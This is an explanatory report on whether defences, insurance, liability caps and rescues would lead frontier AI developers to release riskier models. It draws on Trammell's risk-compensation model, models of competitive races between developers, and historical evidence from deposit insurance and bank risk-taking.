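# Whether societal safety nets would lead AI developers to release more dangerous models

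## The worry and the terms needed to test it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As these models get better at finding software flaws or answering questions about dangerous biology, governments and researchers have begun preparing for one to help someone do serious damage. Some preparations, such as better-defended computer networks or stocks of vaccines, reduce the damage. Others, such as insurance or a legal limit on what a developer owes, settle who pays for it. In this report, a safety net is anything that reduces the harm from an AI release or moves its cost off the developer.

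Safety nets that reduce damage have broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incident response and resilience as necessary for managing AI risk in the long term, particularly where prevention is difficult. The worry is that a developer that can count on a safety net will release a model it would otherwise have held back. Economists have long suspected that insured banks and rescued companies take more risks for the same reason.

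### One release decision under four safety nets

A developer whose new model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software can sell the model to everyone, or only to vetted companies that will use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic faced this choice with its model Mythos. According to *The Case for AI Regulation*, a commentary in the magazine Persuasion, the company judged Mythos too dangerous for public release and shared it with partners it chose.

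Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a public release would earn $1 billion more than a restricted one, and would add five percentage points to the chance of an attack that does $30 billion of damage. The extra harm to expect is 5 per cent of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion. A developer that had to pay for all of it would restrict the model. Each of four safety nets reverses that decision:

| Safety net | Developer's expected cost from a public release | Expected harm from that release | Who bears the rest |
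|---|---|---|---|
| None; the developer pays in full | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nobody |
| Outside defences that cut the damage to $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nobody |
| Insurance for the whole loss, at the same premium either way | Nothing extra | $1.5 billion | The insurer |
| A liability cap of $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $1.5 billion | The victims |
| An expected government rescue above $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Taxpayers |

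With outside defences in place, the developer gains $1 billion from a release that does $0.5 billion of expected harm, so changing its mind and releasing the model may be sensible. Under insurance, the cap or the rescue, the expected harm stays at $1.5 billion, but someone else pays for it.

The effect of each arrangement depends on its details. An insurer that charged $1.5 billion more for a public release would restore the incentive the developer had before it was insured. A price that rises with the danger the insured party creates is called a risk-based premium. Some industries also use a retrospective premium, which every member owes after one member has an accident. A liability cap limits what a firm must pay, whereas a liability shield frees it from some claims, usually on conditions. A rescue is one form of backstop, which is a government's promise, stated or merely expected, to cover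 losses that private parties cannot. Backstops weaken market discipline, which is the pressure from lenders, customers or investors who would lose money if a firm took too much risk.

A safety net may also leave the decision unchanged. If the public release earned $2 billion more, the developer would choose it even if it paid for the harm in full, and outside defences would then prevent $1 billion of expected harm without making the developer less cautious. A safety net can reduce caution only if developers are already holding back. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that safety concerns were barely restraining developers when it was written, but that this could well change once models offered larger gains at larger risk. Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests that developers have since shown at least some restraint.

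### Societal adaptation and its fixed point

Much of the thinking about outside defences goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the path from an AI system to a bad outcome into five steps. Somebody develops a capability (development), it becomes available to users (diffusion), one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm (use), the use does some immediate damage (initial harm), and further consequences follow (impact). In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, fraudulent emails that each target a particular person. The initial harm is that the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files. The impact comes later, when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

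Interventions at the first two steps change the model or who can get it: a developer might train it to refuse harmful requests, or release it in stages. Societal adaptation begins further down the chain, and Bernardi and colleagues divide it by where it acts:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can keep its staff's contact details out of reach, and the state can threaten punishment.
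- Defence takes the harmful use as given and lowers the chance that it succeeds, for example through staff training, warnings about suspect emails and tight limits on who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy takes the break-in as given and limits what follows. The manufacturer might have planted misleading documents on its servers. For attacks on infrastructure, the suggestions include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid and compensation schemes.

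Compensation fits a little awkwardly with these other measures. It spares victims some hardship, but if the developer would otherwise have paid them, a publicly funded scheme also moves the developer's bill to taxpayers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also groups different kinds of measures together, listing insurance in a table of resilience measures alongside incident response and third-party audits. Anyone testing the worry has to consider these measures separately, because a country can build some kinds of "resilience" without preventing any attacks.

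Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as a reduction in expected harm "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". That assumption is harmless when sorting interventions, but it may fail as a forecast. The worry is that developers may respond to better defences by releasing stronger models more widely.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because it would make open development less harmful, including the release of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. Without adaptation, they write, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness. Their argument contains the same causal link as the worry, that defences lead to freer release, but counts freer release as a benefit.

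There is good reason to treat the spread of AI capabilities as largely beyond any one company's control. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Models also leak and may be stolen. If attackers will get a capability anyway, a developer's caution can at best delay them, so a safety net that weakened that caution would do less harm.

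### Why people take more risk under protection

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Adolph's *Misapplying moral hazard* gives the example of a household that builds an expensive house on land that routinely floods, because insurance will pay. Adolph also warns that moral hazard may be the most misapplied and overused idea in economics. That caution is fair in this debate, where people often use the phrase in place of evidence.

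Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, even when one bears the loss oneself. A driver with better brakes drives faster, though he could still be hurt in a crash. The usual remedies for moral hazard, such as making the insured party pay the first part of any loss, don't reduce risk compensation, because the person taking the risk already bears the loss.

Care is the precaution someone takes each time they do something risky, and activity is how much of it they do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a motorist's caution per mile and the number of miles driven. For a developer, care includes the testing before each release, and activity covers how many models it releases, how capable they are and how many people can use them. Trout, who has a professional interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial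 Intelligence Underwriting Company, mostly sets activity aside because care is harder for an insurer to assess and because activity levels tend to improve when care does. Setting activity aside seems premature for AI releases. A developer could test every model scrupulously and still cause more harm by releasing stronger ones to more people, so evidence about care alone cannot show whether safety nets would lead to more dangerous releases.

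A party is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the term for people and firms that cannot fully pay what a court says they owe. If the developer in the example owned only $12 billion, it would expect to lose at most 5 per cent of that, or $0.6 billion, and would choose the public release even without a safety net. A liability cap of $20 billion would not change that reasoning. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes the extreme case, a catastrophe after which courts could hold few if any parties to account.

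Bengio and colleagues judge that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from their models. The comparison should therefore start from today's already weak incentives for caution, rather than from full liability, and measure how much further a new safety net would weaken them.

### Three routes from a safety net to a riskier release

The most familiar route is that the developer bears less of the financial loss. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a legal research memo, describes how a laboratory may run shallower evaluations, give its models more autonomy or bring launches forward once an insurer shares its losses. The memo argues that deductibles, risk-based premiums and inspections by the insurer can counter much of this. That depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability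 Insurance* (2005), compulsory insurance tends to improve precaution when insurers can observe it and to reduce precaution when they cannot.

A safety net may also lead a developer to judge a release safer, even if the developer would have to pay for all the damage. Some researchers want developers to make this judgement systematically. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-assisted attacks and how well it can cope and adapt, and suggest that developers use them in risk assessments before release. This is reasonable, because a model that helps to write malicious software is less dangerous where organisations patch quickly. But a developer that overrates a country's defences and relaxes its own precautions to match will do more harm than one that ignores those defences, and they are hard to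 assess. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they had no agreed baseline and found it difficult to say whether the country's resilience was adequate. Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks in particular.

A model can also spread to countries that lack the defences of the country where it was built. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a post on LessWrong, supports work on resilience but argues that progress in the countries that build frontier models does not give developers a "blank cheque", because the same models will reach places with weaker health systems and fewer engineers to restore a failed grid.

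The remaining route is political, with the public and regulators asking developers for less restraint. The LessWrong post warns about both regulation and developers that rely on rich countries' defences. Climate policy has seen a long dispute of this kind, in which critics feared that adaptation, and later geoengineering, would weaken the will to cut emissions. A developer's own incentives need not change for this to happen, since the rule that would have restrained it comes later or is weaker. This route is probably the hardest to study, because it requires guessing which laws legislators would have passed without the safety net.

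### What a test must show

Governments tend to protect industries that were already dangerous, so a string of accidents in a protected industry is little evidence that protection encouraged risk-taking. A fair test must establish both that the protected party took more risk than it would have without the net and that the added risk outweighed the harm the net prevented.

Answering the first part requires comparing similar firms with and without protection, or the same firms before and after a law changed. A positive answer would not decide the second part, as road safety shows. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Yet *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of Bernardi's group, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the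 number of vehicles kept growing. Both can be true, because drivers may offset only part of a safety gain, and the total death toll cannot show how much they offset.

The earlier figures illustrate the second part for AI. The developer restricts its model if there are no outside defences but releases it if there are, resulting in expected harm of $0.5 billion. On those facts alone, the defences make potential victims worse off, whatever the release is worth to everyone else. Now suppose that an equivalent model might reach attackers anyway, through a rival or a theft, and that a second source would add no further harm. Without defences, the expected harm if attackers get such a model is $1.5 billion. If the chance of this is above one in three, the defences reduce expected harm even though they led the developer to release, because a third of $1.5 billion is $0.5 billion.

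A safety net that only shifts the cost to someone else offers no such saving, but it can still pass the test if whoever takes on the cost demands precautions in return. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect", meaning that the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates, compared with a world where liability, markets and self-interest operate without insurance.

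There is very little evidence from AI on either part. Frontier developers are few, they make release decisions largely in private, and the rivalry between them changes at the same time as any protection does. The large insured losses that would reveal an effect have not accumulated, and many of the safety nets under discussion are still proposals. Researchers have therefore drawn on other industries. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), for example, bases a scheme for AI liability on the record of nuclear power. Between them, banking, nuclear power and oil drilling have laws that changed on known dates, firms to compare and decades of recorded losses.

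When lenders or customers kept protected firms careful in another industry, the findings from that industry apply only partly to AI. Trout's review of the economic theory suggests that market pressure can replace much of liability's effect on safety when a product injures its own buyers, but less of it when the product injures strangers. A hospital that loses its network to an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customer, in which case it has no business to withdraw.

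## A model of how a developer responds to a safety net

In *Notes on risk compensation* (May 2024), the economist Philip Trammell worked out how far risk compensation can offset the benefit of better defences. He had in mind AI systems that could wipe out humanity, but the same mathematics applies to anyone deciding how much of something to release, when there is one bad outcome of fixed value and one good outcome that improves the more they release. Below, "accident" means any such bad outcome, including an attack by someone who misuses the system.

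### One developer and one choice

Trammell's model has three quantities:

- C is the capability the developer releases, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely people use it. C = 0 is the most the developer can release without any risk.
- S is the safety work that other people have done before the developer chooses. Outside defences belong here if they make an accident less likely.
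- k is what the developer would lose in an accident, compared with staying at C = 0.

Trammell measures C in units of benefit to the developer. Its payoff is C + k if all goes well and zero if there is an accident. The chance that all goes well is exp(−C/S), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C/S. This chance is 1 when C is zero, falls as the developer releases more, and rises with safety work. The developer picks the C that gives the largest value of

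exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the payoff from success by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success by the proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer releases nothing risky. Otherwise, given its choice, the chance of success is exp(−1 + k/S). This falls as S rises, so safety work by others makes an accident more likely.

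When k = 1, the developer stays at C = 0 if S = 1, and there is no accident. At S = 2 it releases 1 unit of capability and has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. At S = 4 it releases 3 units and the chance falls to 47 per cent. The chance falls because doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 makes each unit of capability about half as risky, but the developer triples its release.

The result holds only if k is positive, meaning that the developer would rather forgo a risky release than have an accident. Trammell thinks this is the usual case. If k were zero, the chance of success would stay at 37 per cent however much safety work others did. If the developer preferred an accident to no release, safety work would help.

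Trammell compares safety work to a farming improvement that makes carrots cheaper. Shoppers will buy more carrots, but whether they also buy more potatoes depends on their tastes. In the same way, safety work lowers the risk that comes with a given level of capability, and a developer may respond by adding enough capability to bring the total risk back to where it was, or higher. He also points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

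### Why a ceiling on capability stops the offset

Flying became much safer per flight once it was common. The simple model cannot produce this result because it puts no limit on how much the developer can gain by releasing more. Airline passengers gain very little from a recklessly flown plane, perhaps a few minutes and some money off the ticket. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on C.

Suppose the ceiling is 3 and k is still 1. The developer reaches the ceiling at S = 4, where it has a 47 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. It has nothing more to release after that, so further safety work only reduces risk. The chance rises to 69 per cent at S = 8 and 90 per cent at S = 30. Without the ceiling, the developer would release 29 units at S = 30 and have a 38 per cent chance of avoiding an accident.

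Technology, running costs, customer demand or a regulator can set a ceiling on capability, and Trammell suggests policies that combine safety work with such a cap. A developer's response to a safety net depends on how far below its ceiling it has chosen to stay. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its dangers put most people off. If heroin were made exactly as safe as alcohol, he argues, more people would probably use it than drink now, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

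Trammell would rather improve the safety of a moderately capable system that its developer would release anyway than make it safe to release a stronger system that its developer is holding back for fear of an accident. For outside defences, this favours fixing weaknesses that existing models can already exploit. A defence that works equally well against much stronger models protects more people if developers don't change which models they release, but it also gives them more reason to release stronger ones.

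### Nets that change what the developer loses

Trammell varies S and holds k fixed. Liability caps, insurance and expected rescues lower k, because they reduce what the developer loses in an accident. This report extends his model to cover them, using hypothetical numbers. If S = 2 and k = 1, the developer releases 1 unit and the chance of an accident is 39 per cent. If a safety net cuts k to 0.5 while S stays at 2, the developer releases 1.5 units and the chance of an accident rises to 53 per cent.

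Suppose also that an accident does 100 units of damage in total, most of it to people the developer will never compensate. The table compares safety nets that lower the developer's loss, the damage or the chance of an accident.

| Change from the starting point | Capability released | Chance of an accident | Damage if it happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 39% | 100 | 39 |
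| A cap halves the developer's loss | 1.5 | 53% | 100 | 53 |
| Defences halve the damage to everyone, including the developer | 1.5 | 53% | 50 | 26 |
| Defences halve the damage to others only | 1 | 39% | 50 | 20 |
| Defences double S | 3 | 53% | 100 | 53 |

The cap leads to the same release as the defences that halve everyone's damage, but expected damage rises to 53 with the cap and falls to 26 with the defences. Expected damage would stay at its original level if the loss were about 75, so a net that halves the developer's own loss must prevent more than about a quarter of the total damage to reduce expected damage.

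Defences that protect only other people do better still, because they give the developer no new reason to release more. Much of the damage from AI misuse may fall on people other than the developer. If a hospital could never have recovered its losses from the developer, a backup system that keeps the hospital running doesn't change the developer's finances. The backup could still affect the developer's release decision if the developer cared about harm to the hospital for other reasons, such as reputation or conscience, since k includes those too.

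Doubling S and halving k produce the same chance of an accident, because that chance depends only on the ratio of k to S. But the developer releases 3 units when S is doubled and 1.5 when k is halved, so society may get twice the benefit for the same risk, a difference that can't be seen from accident rates alone.

Even a safety net that reduces the damage from a given release can raise expected damage if the developer was close to releasing nothing. At S = 1.25 and k = 1, the developer releases only a quarter of a unit, and expected damage is 18. Defences that halve everyone's damage would lead it to release three times as much, and expected damage would rise to 23.

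If the safety net that halves k is insurance, a premium equal to the expected payout at each level of capability would bring the developer back to releasing 1 unit. With a fixed premium, the developer would still release 1.5 units.

### Releases that benefit the developer but not society

The damage to other people creates a further problem, which *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the "dangerous valley". Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developer intended. As this work makes a system safer, releasing it may start to benefit the developer well before it would benefit society, because the developer bears only part of the damage.

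Trammell's formulas give a rough idea of how wide such a valley might be. If k stays at 1, the ceiling stays at 3, and society gains as much as the developer from a successful release but loses 5 in an accident, the developer starts releasing risky systems once S passes 1. Those releases leave society better off than it would be without them only once S passes about 6.4, so safety work that stops at S = 4 makes society worse off. If a liability cap cut k to 0.5, the valley would begin earlier, at S = 0.5.

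Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block releases that carry more risk than society will accept, and better security to stop reckless groups from stealing a model and releasing it. They are confident that such measures can deal with the problem well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial, and they still want governments and foundations to fund it.

They also warn that alignment work may create a false sense of security. In Trammell's model, a developer that believes others have done twice as much safety work as they have will choose C = 2S − k. At S = 2 and k = 1, it releases 3 units instead of 1, and its chance of avoiding an accident is 22 per cent instead of 61. Overestimating safety work by a constant factor makes every release more dangerous, but it doesn't change whether more safety work raises or lowers the risk. The developer responds more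 strongly to new safety work when it overestimates how much each improvement has achieved.

### Several developers in competition

A developer with rivals has another reason to release more, since being more cautious may mean losing the market to a rival. Racing drivers seem to respond very strongly to safer cars, and Trammell suspects this is because going slightly faster can greatly improve their chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) similarly finds that races between states to develop a dangerous military technology are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory.

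Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and several co-authors have built a model in which competing companies trade safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it for a general audience. After a safety breakthrough, each company can offer the same performance at less risk, or accept more risk to get ahead. Competition pushes companies towards performance, which can cancel the breakthrough's entire benefit. Like Trammell's ceiling, a "performance boundary" limits this offset, because beyond it further performance costs too much. Safety improvements may therefore help most when companies are careless, since companies that are already fairly careful have more room to increase performance in response.

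Modeling Cooperation is less pessimistic than Trammell about the size of the effect. In the competition model, risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough only if the breakthrough improves safety at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. In Trammell's model, a developer well below its ceiling normally takes on enough extra risk to more than cancel the safety gain. They disagree about what risk and reward look like for real systems, which can't be settled with more algebra.

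*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rival states whose technical knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. A more capable version gives the state that deploys it a better chance of winning but makes a disaster for both states more likely. Small safety gains can lead the states to deploy more dangerous versions, but past a certain level of safety, every further gain reduces the total risk. That level is lower when the states are more hostile, because hostile states need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous versions. Hostility itself never makes the race safer. Companies may also differ greatly in how much they mind losing to a rival, though they are not enemy states.

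A state that is behind is especially dangerous in this model if it is hostile and close enough to catch up by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some laboratory support for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Participants in an experiment have far less to lose than a company releasing a frontier model, so we can infer little from the result about how large the effect would be in the industry.

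A safety net could also affect whether companies race at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. In the model, the firms can race endlessly if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If that is right, defences that make a disaster less likely might prolong a race that fear would otherwise have stopped.

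Some safety nets help one company more than its rivals. For instance, if lenders expect a government to rescue only the largest developer, they may charge it less interest, which works much like a subsidy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models subsidies for computing power. Each firm divides the computing power it buys between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. When greater performance makes safety harder to achieve, a small subsidy to one firm can make a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because the firm gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety. This result holds only if firms lose something beyond the prize in a disaster, and a generous rescue might remove that additional loss.

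### The assumptions behind the results

The general logic doesn't depend on Trammell's exponential formula. It depends on safety work letting the developer release proportionally more capability at the same risk. For example, if the chance of avoiding an accident were 1 − C²/S and k were zero, that chance would stay at two-thirds whatever others did about safety. But the choice of formula can change the details a great deal. With S/(C + S), another formula Trammell offers, a developer with k = 1 and a capability ceiling of 3 would jump straight to the ceiling once S passed 1. Its chance of avoiding an accident would drop from certainty to about one in four, then begin to recover as S rose further.

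The model also assumes that others do their safety work first and that the developer responds immediately and in full. In practice the response takes time, and the risk is lower until it comes. The model leaves out the developer's own safety work. A developer that relied on outside defences might test less as well as release more, in which case the model would understate the problem.

One reader of Trammell's essay objected that much current safety work helps people see how dangerous a system is, which could make them more cautious. Trammell agreed that his argument does not apply to such work. The objection also applies to societal defences. An exercise that reveals how badly a city would cope with a cyberattack may discourage a developer from releasing a model, even though the exercise is part of preparing for an attack.

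Nobody in this literature has estimated k, S or the distance to the ceiling for an actual AI developer. Jensen and colleagues base the general shape of their performance formula on evidence about how neural networks improve with more computing power, but they assume its input values and compute the outcomes numerically. Trammell says he doesn't know whether risk compensation is large or small for AI. He acknowledges that many studies in other fields have found little or none, though he thinks slow responses may have hidden some of it. He expects that compensation is usually only partial, because safety efforts generally do seem to make things safer when somebody measures the result.

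## Deposit insurance and the risks banks took

Banking has the longest record of what firms do once someone else has promised to cover their losses. Under deposit insurance, a government or a common fund tries to prevent bank runs by promising to repay depositors if their bank fails, usually up to a limit. Banks are vulnerable to runs because they lend most of their deposits for years at a time, while many depositors can withdraw their money on any day. Suppose a bank owes depositors 95, and its loans will bring in 100 if it waits but only 80 if it sells them quickly. If everyone withdraws at once, the bank can pay only about 84 per cent of what it owes, and the last people in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if the bank's loans are sound. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave this problem its standard mathematical form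 in 1983. Insurance solves it by removing depositors' reason to rush, and if everybody believes the promise, it may never cost anything.

Insurance also removes depositors' reason to watch the bank, so they can choose whichever bank pays the most interest. Uninsured depositors who think a bank is taking too much risk can demand a higher interest rate or move their money, and this pressure is the main form of market discipline in banking.

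### Why owners with little to lose prefer a gamble

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and, ignoring interest, its owners can follow a safe plan that leaves 102 or take a gamble that leaves 120 or 80 with equal chance. The gamble is the worse plan, since it leaves only 100 on average. But the owners keep whatever remains after the depositors are paid, and the insurer, not the owners, covers any shortfall.

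| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits of 95: owners receive | 7 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Deposits of 95: insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Deposits of 80: owners receive | 22 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Deposits of 80: insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With deposits of 95, the owners prefer the gamble because it earns them 5.5 more on average than the safe plan. The insurer loses 7.5 on average, so the gamble produces a net loss of 2. With deposits of 80, the owners' own money, which is the bank's capital, absorbs the whole loss, so they choose the safe plan. The owners switch to the gamble once deposits pass 84, when capital is less than 16 per cent of the bank's assets.

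Even with deposits of 95, uninsured depositors could prevent the gamble if they knew about it in advance. They would get only 80 back if it failed, so they would demand 110 if it succeeded, for an average of 95. The owners would then expect 5 from the gamble and 7 from the safe plan, so they would choose the safe plan. Real depositors learn only part of a bank's plans, and learn it late, so market discipline works less reliably than in this example.

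The economist Robert Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance can be priced as an option. In effect, the insurer gives the bank's owners the right to sell its assets for 95, whatever they are worth. That right is worth 15 if the assets end at 80 and nothing if they end at 120, so the insurer's expected loss is the average, 7.5. An option is worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart. If the gamble ended at 130 or 70, the assets would still average 100, but the right would be worth 12.5 on average and the owners' expected payoff would be 17.5. An insurer that charges every bank the same price therefore gives the largest subsidy to the bank that takes the most risk.

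### Insured and uninsured banks side by side

Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before the federal scheme of 1933. The laws covered state-chartered banks. The Supreme Court ruled that national banks, which had federal charters, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed for the same customers. Member banks paid a small annual levy and, if failures drained the fund, an extra levy up to a maximum (a retrospective premium). No state guaranteed the funds.

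In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) used these laws to run what is probably the best test of moral hazard in banking. They collected balance sheets from 1900 to 1920 for 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks in states with deposit insurance and neighbouring states. They measured how insured banks changed relative to national banks in the same states, then subtracted the change in state banks relative to national banks in states without insurance. This removes the effects of anything that affected a whole state or all state banks in the region.

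On this measure, insurance raised deposits at insured banks by 30.8 per cent and loans by 24.9 per cent. Cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets and capital by 2.6 points, leaving the banks less able to meet withdrawals or absorb losses. National banks in the same states, which were uninsured, added cash and capital, so part of the gap comes from uninsured banks becoming more careful. Calomiris and Jaremski suggest that lending was getting riskier at the time and that uninsured banks had to hold more cash and capital to keep their depositors.

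Depositors at uninsured state banks responded to risk, moving money away from banks with a high share of loans or a lot of repossessed property and towards banks with more capital. At insured banks these patterns almost disappeared.

Risky states choosing insurance would not easily explain the results, because deposits and loans had followed similar trends in both groups of states before 1908. Nebraska and South Dakota also passed insurance laws in 1909 that took effect in 1911 and 1916 respectively, and their state banks pulled ahead only after the insurance began.

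Insurance had a larger effect when banks had more opportunity to gamble. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops had risen most in value. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute between one-third and two-thirds of the changes in growth and risk to these local differences. Before the war, insurance reduced the cash share by only 0.4 points, although it already reduced the capital share by 2.2. Someone studying only those quieter years could easily have concluded that insured banks were nearly as prudent as uninsured ones.

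When crop prices collapsed after 1920, all the state schemes suspended payments, and depositors lost money in all but the Texas scheme. Stronger banks escaped the levies by switching to national charters, which left the funds with weaker members and less income. By 1926, deposits and loans at insured banks had probably fallen below what they would have been without insurance. The schemes fail both parts of the test set out at the start of this report, since they added risk and there is no sign that they prevented enough harm to make up for it. But a small fund without state backing could hardly stop a general run, so their collapse is weak evidence of how much harm a government guarantee prevents.

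Felipe Aldunate, however, found that insurance brought faster deposit growth but no additional risk or failures. He compared three insured states with three uninsured neighbours, using one year before insurance and one year after. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute his result to the small sample. The effects they estimate also grow over the years after a law took effect, so a single year would miss some of the response. They cite earlier work by Wheelock and Wilson, which found that insured state banks in Kansas failed much more often than uninsured ones. But joining the insurance system there was voluntary, and the banks that stayed out already had more capital, so insurance can't explain the whole difference.

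### Calm years and crisis years

Cross-country studies cover far more banks, but establishing cause is harder. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) examined 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where insurance covered more, where governments had deregulated interest rates and where institutions were weak. However, some governments may have introduced insurance because they expected banking trouble.

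*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, working paper 2012, journal article 2014) reduced this problem by using the insurance each country had in 2003 to explain what its banks did afterwards. It covered 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries and compared 2004–2006 with the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Its main measure was the z-score, which is the sum of a bank's return on assets and its capital-to-assets ratio, divided by how much the return usually varies. A low score means that a fairly ordinary run of bad results could wipe out the bank's capital.

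In the calm years, banks in insured countries had z-scores about 38 per cent lower than similar banks elsewhere. The gap was larger in countries that guaranteed all deposits without limit, where banks' scores were about half those in other countries. During the crisis, banks in insured countries had scores about 25 per cent higher than similar banks elsewhere. Anginer and colleagues conclude that insurance encourages banks to take risks in good times but makes them more stable in bad ones, and that the harm outweighed the benefit over the full six years.

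I would put more weight on the direction of these results than on their size.

The researchers count a country as insured only if it had an explicit scheme in 2003 and its depositors got all their money back the last time a bank failed. The United States, which insures deposits only up to a limit, was probably not counted as insured. Half of the observations come from countries with about 290 million people or more, but less than a third come from countries counted as insured. If so, part of the apparent benefit of insurance in 2007–2009 may exist only because the crisis began among American banks.

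Other researchers have found that insurance reduced risk. Anginer and colleagues cite Gropp and Vesala, who linked its adoption in the European Union to lower bank risk, and Karels and McClatchey, who found that it had a stabilising effect on American credit unions. Insurance could reduce risk where people already expect the government to protect every depositor, because an explicit scheme with a limit may leave large depositors with more to lose than before. Credit unions belong to their members, so they have no outside shareholders who would gain from taking more risk.

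### The charter as something to lose

American deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years, although it charged every bank the same rate for decades, which should have encouraged risk-taking from the start. Serious trouble came only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that rules limiting competition had made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, a valuable source of future profit that owners would lose if the bank failed. As competition increased, charters lost value and owners had less reason to be careful.

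Suppose the bank in the worked example, with deposits of 95, also has a charter worth 12 to its owners, which they keep only if the bank survives. The safe plan now gives them 19 and the gamble 18.5, so they choose safety. If competition cuts the charter's value to 8, the safe plan gives them 15 and the gamble 16.5, so they choose the gamble, even though the insurance hasn't changed. The charter's value corresponds to *k* in Trammell's model, the loss that the party taking the risk would suffer in an accident.

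Keeley's 1988 working paper used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 to test whether falling charter values lead insured banks to raise their default risk by holding riskier assets and less capital. The history fits his account, but later research on the question has produced mixed results. Protecting charters also costs customers money, because they pay for the profits that keep a sheltered bank cautious.

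The savings and loan crisis shows what can happen when owners have nothing left to lose. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than they earned on old mortgages, and many became effectively insolvent. Deposit insurance let insolvent thrifts keep attracting deposits, though it had not caused the losses from rising rates. Regulators let many of these thrifts stay open, and Congress widened the range of investments they could make and, in 1980, raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000.

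Such a thrift might have deposits of 95 and a safe plan that would leave it with assets of 92. Under that plan, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 3. A gamble with equal chances of leaving assets of 110 or 60 averages only 85, but it gives the owners 7.5 on average and raises the insurer's expected payment to 17.5. Closing the thrift at once would cost the insurer far less. More than a thousand thrifts eventually failed, and taxpayers bore most of the cost. Fraud and falling property prices in some regions also contributed, so insurance does not explain the whole cost. The delay in closing insolvent thrifts probably did more damage than the original promise to insure deposits.

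### Supervision, capital and the price of cover

Congress responded in 1991 with a law aimed at both problems. It required supervisors to restrict a bank more tightly as its capital fell and to close it before the capital was gone. It also required the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the federal scheme, to charge riskier banks higher premiums.

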